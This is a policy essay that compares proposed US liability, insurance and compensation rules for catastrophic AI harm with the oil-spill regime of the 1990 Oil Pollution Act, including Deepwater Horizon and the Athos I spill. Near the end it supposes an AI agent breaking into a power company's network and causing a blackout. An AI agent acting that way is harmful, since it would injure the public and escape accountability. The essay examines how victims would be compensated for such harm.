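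To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Before releasing the model, it also had to publish a safety and security protocol, explaining how it tested for and limited the risk of critical harm, and a transparency report summarising the results. It could redact both to protect trade secrets, and it could skip a new protocol if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated. A developer could also comply by accepting the EU's safety rules for the most powerful models or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

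OpenAI testified in favour of the bill and argued that differing state rules would create friction without making AI much safer. It also said the approach would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. The case for immunity has some merit, since many of the worst scenarios involve a criminal who misuses a general-purpose tool. A developer that must pay for every such crime might withhold a model useful to millions of people. Immunity in exchange for testing and disclosure would also give developers a reason to do both.

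But under the bill's thresholds, a developer could have owed less for doing more damage. Suppose a developer publishes its documents and then carelessly lets its model help with a chemical attack that does $900 million of property damage and injures few people. The harm is below the threshold, so the victims can sue. If the attack does $1.1 billion of damage, the developer owes nothing. The shipping law of 1851 has a similar fault, since a shipowner owes less when its ship is more badly damaged.

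Under the oil cap, the owner of a large tanker still owes many millions of dollars, backed by a guarantor and the Fund. SB 3444 would have reduced a qualifying developer's liability for the largest disasters to zero. None of the conditions that PPC Land lists requires the developer to buy insurance or contribute to a fund, so the victims would have borne the loss. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested that compulsory insurance would be a better step, because it would push insurers to work out how large the risks are.

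Anthropic opposed the bill, and the policy director of Secure AI, an advocacy project, said that 90 per cent of Illinois residents in its poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. By April the sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that Illinois then enacted a different law, Senate Bill 315, which requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

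### Why some would put regulation first

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability and insurance will make AI safe, because those tools have done little for computer security. Companies have bought cyber insurance for more than two decades. In theory, insurers should have learned which safeguards prevent break-ins and charged less to customers that used them.

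This did not happen partly because lawyers often run the investigation after a break-in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with such incidents. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing and restricted who could see the findings, because opponents might obtain the documents and use them in court. This fear of liability left insurers struggling to find out what had gone wrong and made it harder for everyone to learn from the incident.

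Cyber insurers did become stricter after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, and many began refusing customers that lacked basic protections such as a second login step. But they learned this from many claims, while an insurer of AI catastrophes would have to learn before the first big one. Trout accepts much of this criticism of competing insurers, which is why he prefers a mutual with access to its members' engineers. A mutual would be better informed, but its members' lawyers would still have reason to keep damaging findings out of writing.

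Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. A developer that tests whether its model can help make a nerve agent, and finds that it can, has created evidence for a future plaintiff and can no longer say that it did not know.

How much a developer gains from staying ignorant of a flaw depends on the type of liability. In a negligence case, what the developer knew can decide the outcome. Under strict liability it pays whether or not it knew, so it gains less from ignorance and can save money by finding the flaw. But ignorance becomes more useful again wherever the law treats knowing misconduct more harshly. A developer with an oil-style cap could lose it by ignoring a danger it had found, and under SB 3444 it could have lost its immunity by acting recklessly. Both laws would need to require the tests so that a developer could not protect itself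 by skipping them. Under the oil statute, a company that fails to report a spill similarly loses both its cap and its defences.

Geistfeld (2026) examines insurability, or whether insurers can cover such risks at all. An insurer covering 10,000 houses, each with a one per cent chance of burning down in a year, can expect about 100 fires a year. If the fires are independent, the number will be between 80 and 120 in most years. An insurer covering five frontier developers cannot rely on such an average. It will probably receive no catastrophic claims for years, and then one that could exceed all the premiums it has collected. If the developers use similar methods, several could fail at the same time.

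Private insurers faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957. They had almost no accidents to learn from, but they still offered $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government guaranteed another $500 million. A lack of data limits how much cover insurers will sell, but it does not always stop them from selling some. Trout's estimate of a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI fits that pattern. That amount would leave nearly all the loss from a catastrophe uninsured, and the case for regulation is strong for that part of the risk.

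Regulators need to know what to require. According to PPC Land, Weil told Politico that scientists have a fairly clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear disasters but not of which would prevent AI disasters. He concluded that a government promise to cover the largest AI losses, without nuclear-style regulation, "would be like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". But if nobody knows which rules work, relying on regulation alone is risky too. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Congress can combine the two under the oil law's approach, since tanker owners face both federal safety rules and strict liability.

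### US law in December 2026

The Trump administration now favours liability under existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is a change of emphasis from an earlier White House framework, which, The Fulcrum reported, opposed open-ended liability and holding developers liable for misuse by third parties.

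In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found that legal experts doubted existing law was strong enough to support these demands. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who runs the model. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reported Weil's point that existing law may leave nobody to sue when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

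Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close that gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law, as 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. The bill bases liability on fault, but the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm asked Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September to go further and make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries linked to AI cyber incidents, LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

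Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is closer to the oil law. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither Wu nor Stanciuc describes a cap, compulsory insurance or a fund. A developer with few assets could therefore owe far more than it could pay, and the draft's supporters have not explained where the rest would come from.

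Trahan's office has also promoted a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, which relies on regulation. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Together, the two drafts would give AI a mix of safety rules and strict liability similar to the oil industry's, but without that industry's insurance or fund.

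The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let individuals and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before deploying a system there. A ship similarly needs a certificate before it can trade, but that certificate proves that someone can pay, while naming an agent only ensures that the developer can be sued.

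| Proposal | Strict liability | Cap | Compulsory cover | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Yes, for catastrophes | No | No | No |
| Weil | Yes, plus punitive damages | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No | Full immunity if conditions are met | None reported | None reported |
| Trump administration | Only where existing law provides it | No new cap | No | No |
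| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| CLAIM Act draft | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |

States could fill some of these gaps. Bills in New York and Rhode Island would increase developers' liability, while other states have considered protecting companies that follow recognised safety practices, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. But in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. The administration expects lawsuits to keep developers careful, and most of the liability law it now relies on is state law, so a broad federal ban could block some of those lawsuits.

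## What the oil record shows on the disputed points

The AI proposals depend on predictions about how companies, insurers and governments will behave. Oil companies have operated under the 1990 Act for thirty-six years, which is long enough to check some of those predictions, though the evidence is seldom clear-cut.

### Care under a cap

Opponents of liability caps expect a company to neglect any harm it won't have to pay for. Trout expects a cap to make developers more careful than they are now, if the cap is well above their assets and insurance covers the full amount.

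The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 kept a cap on tanker owners' liability but raised it from $150 per gross ton to $1,200. It also widened the damages owners had to pay, required double hulls and made owners prepare spill response plans.

The volume of oil spilled into American waters dropped steeply in the 1990s, most of all from tankers and barges. It had averaged 11.8 million gallons a year from 1973 to 1990, according to Scientific American. The Congressional Research Service thinks the threat of unlimited liability was probably a significant reason for the drop, along with the cost of the Exxon Valdez spill, which came to about $2 billion for clean-up and $1 billion for damage to natural resources.

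Spills kept falling after that. Insurance Journal's *Oil Spills Dropped Dramatically Last Decade* (2022) reports that tankers spilled an average of 1.6 million gallons a year in the 1990s and 61,600 in the 2010s, a drop of 96 per cent. Double hulls probably explain much of this later improvement. But they can't explain the 80 per cent drop in oil spilled from pipelines, which apparently came from better inspection and maintenance.

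The phase-out of single-hull tankers began only in 1995, so the years just before that best show the Act's other effects. There were no major spills off the US coast in the first half of 1992, compared with an average of 3.4 for the same months over the previous 14 years. The spill analyst Richard Golob thought the Act was probably the main reason, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Decline Listed for Spills off the US* (1992), but six months of data is weak evidence on its own.

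In *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (2008), Homan and Steiner, both formerly of the Coast Guard, tried to separate the effect of double hulls from that of the rest of the Act. They modelled the number of spills from tankers and barges between 1976 and 2004, controlling for oil traffic, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil. They included one term for the share of tankers with double hulls and another, starting in 1991, for everything else in the Act. The 1991 term was associated with about 63 per cent fewer spills of more than 10,000 gallons. The double-hull term was associated with a further reduction in these large spills in the yearly data, but not in the quarterly data. They estimated that without the Act there would have been 26 large spills in 2004 instead of five.

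The 1991 term cannot separate the effect of liability from the effects of stricter inspections, response plans or the shock of the Exxon Valdez spill. Spills had also been falling before the Act, and the estimate of 26 comes from fitting a model to only 15 yearly observations and projecting it 14 years ahead. Still, something besides double hulls seems to have reduced spills, and higher liability plausibly contributed.

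The oil record does not show whether a cap weakens care, because tanker owners had one both before and after 1990, but it does suggest that raising a low cap can help. The tanker cap also matters less often than one would expect from the debate about it. When the Coast Guard last raised the limits, it estimated that the change would affect at most three vessels a year. In nearly all other spills, the owner pays the full cost with or without a cap.

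A blowout at an offshore well can cost far more. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, called the $75 million cap on damages then in force "paltry". They argued that it gave a company drilling an expensive deepwater well little reason to be careful, beyond avoiding the gross negligence that would remove the cap. This slightly overstates the problem, since the company also faced unlimited clean-up costs.

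They also warned that abolishing the cap alone could attract small firms that would go bankrupt rather than pay. They therefore proposed unlimited strict liability, a requirement that operators prove they could pay about $20 billion, and a yearly tax on the risk above that amount. If a well had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion spill, the operator would owe $30 million a year, one-thousandth of the $30 billion it could not cover. Trout's fee on training runs follows the same logic.

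Unlimited liability does not guarantee care either. Japanese law set no cap on a nuclear operator's liability. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power raised its estimate of the largest tsunami that could hit its Fukushima plant to about 18 feet, above the 13-foot bluff there. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a report that the company's only apparent response was to raise one pump by eight inches. The wave that struck in 2011 was 47 feet high.

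Care would be harder to measure in AI than in shipping. Tankers had enough spills each year for researchers to count, but AI catastrophes would be too rare. Comparing states would not help much, because a developer releases the same model nationwide and has to satisfy the strictest state. A better test would compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the Future of Life Institute's bill. Researchers could look at what each spent on safety testing, and how many serious faults outside testers found in its models, before and after the law took effect.

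### The cap after Deepwater Horizon

Supporters value a liability cap because it lets insurers and investors know the most they can lose. Opponents worry that victims will bear any losses above it. In the largest test so far, the Deepwater Horizon spill, the cap did not limit what BP paid.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. The well leaked for almost three months. A federal court later found that about 134 million gallons of oil had reached the sea, roughly twelve times as much as in the Exxon Valdez spill.

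The Act capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million. In June, President Barack Obama publicly accused BP of recklessness, and at his urging the company created a $20 billion fund for claims. In October, BP told the court that it was waiving the cap, while denying gross negligence. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that BP had little chance of keeping the cap and had a reputation to protect among American customers.

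Judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent in September 2014, almost four years after the waiver. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion. Much of that went to clean-up and penalties, which the cap did not limit. But BP's 2016 settlement with the federal and state governments included $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, a category the cap covers, and that amount alone was more than a hundred times the cap.

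Congress did not raise the liability cap after the Deepwater Horizon spill. In May 2010 Democratic senators proposed raising it to $10 billion, but Republicans blocked the bill, arguing that only the largest companies could then afford to drill. The House voted in July to remove the cap, but the Senate never voted on that bill. The Interior Department has since adjusted the cap for inflation, to $133.65 million in 2014 and $167.8 million today.

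A poorer operator could not have paid what BP did. BP had revenues of $297 billion in 2010. Transocean, which owned the rig and was the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, had revenues of $11.6 billion in 2009, less than a fifth of BP's eventual bill.

Suppose a spill today costs $5 billion to clean up and does $20 billion of damage, and all the claims qualify for the Fund. Leaving aside the operator's small compulsory guarantee, the bill would divide like this:

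| Operator | Operator pays | The Fund pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company that waives or loses the cap | $25 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Company with $8 billion that loses the cap | $8 billion | $1.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Either company, if the cap holds | $5.17 billion | $1.5 billion | $18.33 billion |

Removing the cap gets victims another $2.8 billion from the smaller company, but most of their losses remain unpaid. Tokyo Electric was in a similar position after Fukushima. Its liability had no cap, and its chairman said, "No matter how much money we have, it will not be enough."

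The leading AI developers, like BP, are rich, want to keep their customers, and need the government's goodwill, so they would probably come under the same pressure to pay more than a cap required. But BP could pay over many years because it went on selling oil. A developer's value depends much more on what investors expect it to earn, and it could lose most of that value if its main model caused a catastrophe. A small developer that had published its model's weights might have little to lose.

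One accident cannot show how often liability caps fail to hold, and no US nuclear accident has come close to the nuclear cap. Without another disaster, the best evidence would come from a financial stress test in which regulators ask each developer how much money it could raise, and how quickly, if it had to withdraw its main model tomorrow.

### Insurers in 1994 and 2026

Trout thinks a well-designed insurance mandate could create a suitable insurer, if necessary a mutual that AI developers set up. Sceptics expect insurers to avoid a risk they cannot price. If the law required insurance and nobody sold it, developers would have to stop work.

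Losing access to insurance can stop a trade. According to CSIS, American and European sanctions in 2012 cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted.

Shipowners had a similar fear in 1994. Most of the world's fleet got its liability insurance from the clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. The clubs would still cover pollution, but they refused to act as guarantors, which could have kept tankers out of the United States. The shipping industry had already threatened to boycott American ports over the new liability.

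The government kept to its deadline of 28 December 1994, and new companies took the clubs' place as guarantors. One was Shoreline, a mutual that issued only these guarantees and began operating on the day of the deadline. The oil trade continued, and more than 23,000 vessels have since obtained certificates.

The episode suggests that insurers' statements before a deadline are a poor predictor of what the market will do after it. But the new guarantors were taking on a familiar risk, since insurers had covered oil spills for decades. The clubs objected to direct suits, not to pollution cover itself. The sums were also modest. At $1,200 a ton, the owner of a 60,000-ton tanker had to prove it could pay $72 million.

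Insurers know much less about AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse to pay even when the use of AI was only alleged.

Insurers with these approvals might not use them. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. CSIS reproduces an industry chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That count exaggerates the gap because it includes combinations nobody would expect to be covered, such as a patent claim under employment insurance. For now, product and general liability policies still cover injuries and physical damage from faulty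 AI.

Some specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Frontier developers can get more. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million, less than a sixth of the $2 billion minimum that Trout proposes. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, but captives would not count under his plan, and CSIS notes that they add nothing to the wider market's capacity.

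A fault in an AI model could also produce many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon worries about one mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A tanker spill may harm thousands of people, but it involves one ship and one guarantee with a fixed limit. Compulsory cover for developers could also have a fixed limit, and insurers would find it easier to sell than policies for every business that uses the same model.

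Congress could find out how much insurance is available before it sets a requirement. It could publish the exact terms of a catastrophe policy and invite existing insurers or a new mutual to make binding offers for $500 million and $2 billion of coverage. If nobody offered the larger amount at a price developers could afford, Congress would know roughly how much the government had to supply.

### The Fund and the tracing of blame

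A common fund is supposed to pay victims quickly, before blame is settled. Skeptics expect that the money will run out or that there will be nobody to recover it from. The Athos I spill shows how the oil fund works in a moderate-sized accident.

On 26 November 2004, the tanker Athos I was about 900 feet from its berth at CITGO's refinery on the Delaware River when it hit an abandoned anchor. The anchor pierced the hull, and about 264,000 gallons of heavy crude escaped. The oil forced the Salem nuclear plant to shut down temporarily. Nobody established who had left the anchor there.

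Under the Act, the clean-up of the river did not have to wait for the dispute over who should pay, which lasted more than fifteen years. The ship's owner, Frescati Shipping, was the responsible party. Its liability was capped at about $45 million, and the Fund reimbursed it for a further $88 million. Frescati and the federal government then sought to recover these costs from CITGO, which had chartered the ship under a contract promising a safe berth. In March 2020 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that this promise was a guarantee, so CITGO was liable however careful it had been.

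An $88 million payment equalled almost a fifth of the Fund's balance in fiscal 2006, after more than eleven years without the oil tax. The Fund has far more money now, although the tax has lapsed again.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024, enough to pay for six spills at the current maximum of $1.5 billion each. That would not have covered Deepwater Horizon, and the law at the time limited the Fund to $1 billion per spill. AI catastrophes could be larger still. The Fund grew by about $500 million a year between 2006 and 2024. At that rate, a new AI fund would need almost 250 years to save the $125 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost. To cover such a loss sooner, it would have to charge developers far more than the oil tax raised, borrow money, or collect from the whole industry after an accident.

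Recovering the money also depends on identifying who was responsible. Investigators can usually trace spilled oil to a ship, well or pipeline, but dividing the blame among the companies involved is harder. In 2014, after BP had been paying claims for four years, Judge Barbier assigned 67 per cent of the fault for the Deepwater Horizon spill to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to the contractor Halliburton. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who noted eight main causes involving the three companies, had thought it would be impossible to sort out each company's share.

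With AI, even finding the source of the harm may be difficult. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company's network and causes a blackout. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and a customer gave it instructions. The customer may have used several models, or run a copy of a published model on private computers. Responders to an oil spill know that oil is involved, but Josephine Wolff wrote in Tufts Now in May 2026 that it can be hard to prove that AI played any part in a cyberattack.

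Contracts between AI companies and their customers also make losses harder to recover than the Athos I contract did. Frescati could recover from CITGO because CITGO had guaranteed a safe berth. The standard terms of OpenAI and other developers, as CSIS describes them, limit what they owe a business customer to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. If the company that built the agent had to compensate the blackout's victims, it could recover very little from the developer, even if the model was at fault. The victims, who did not sign that contract, could still sue the developer, but they would need to know which one it was.

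If a law made the developer pay first, victims would not have to argue over each company's share of the liability, but they would still have to identify the model. Independent investigators could test how feasible this is by staging attacks with known models on isolated networks. They would give a second team only the records that companies normally keep, then measure how often the team named the right model and how long it took. If the team usually failed, lawmakers would need to require better records before a compensation fund could be expected to recover much of what it paid out.
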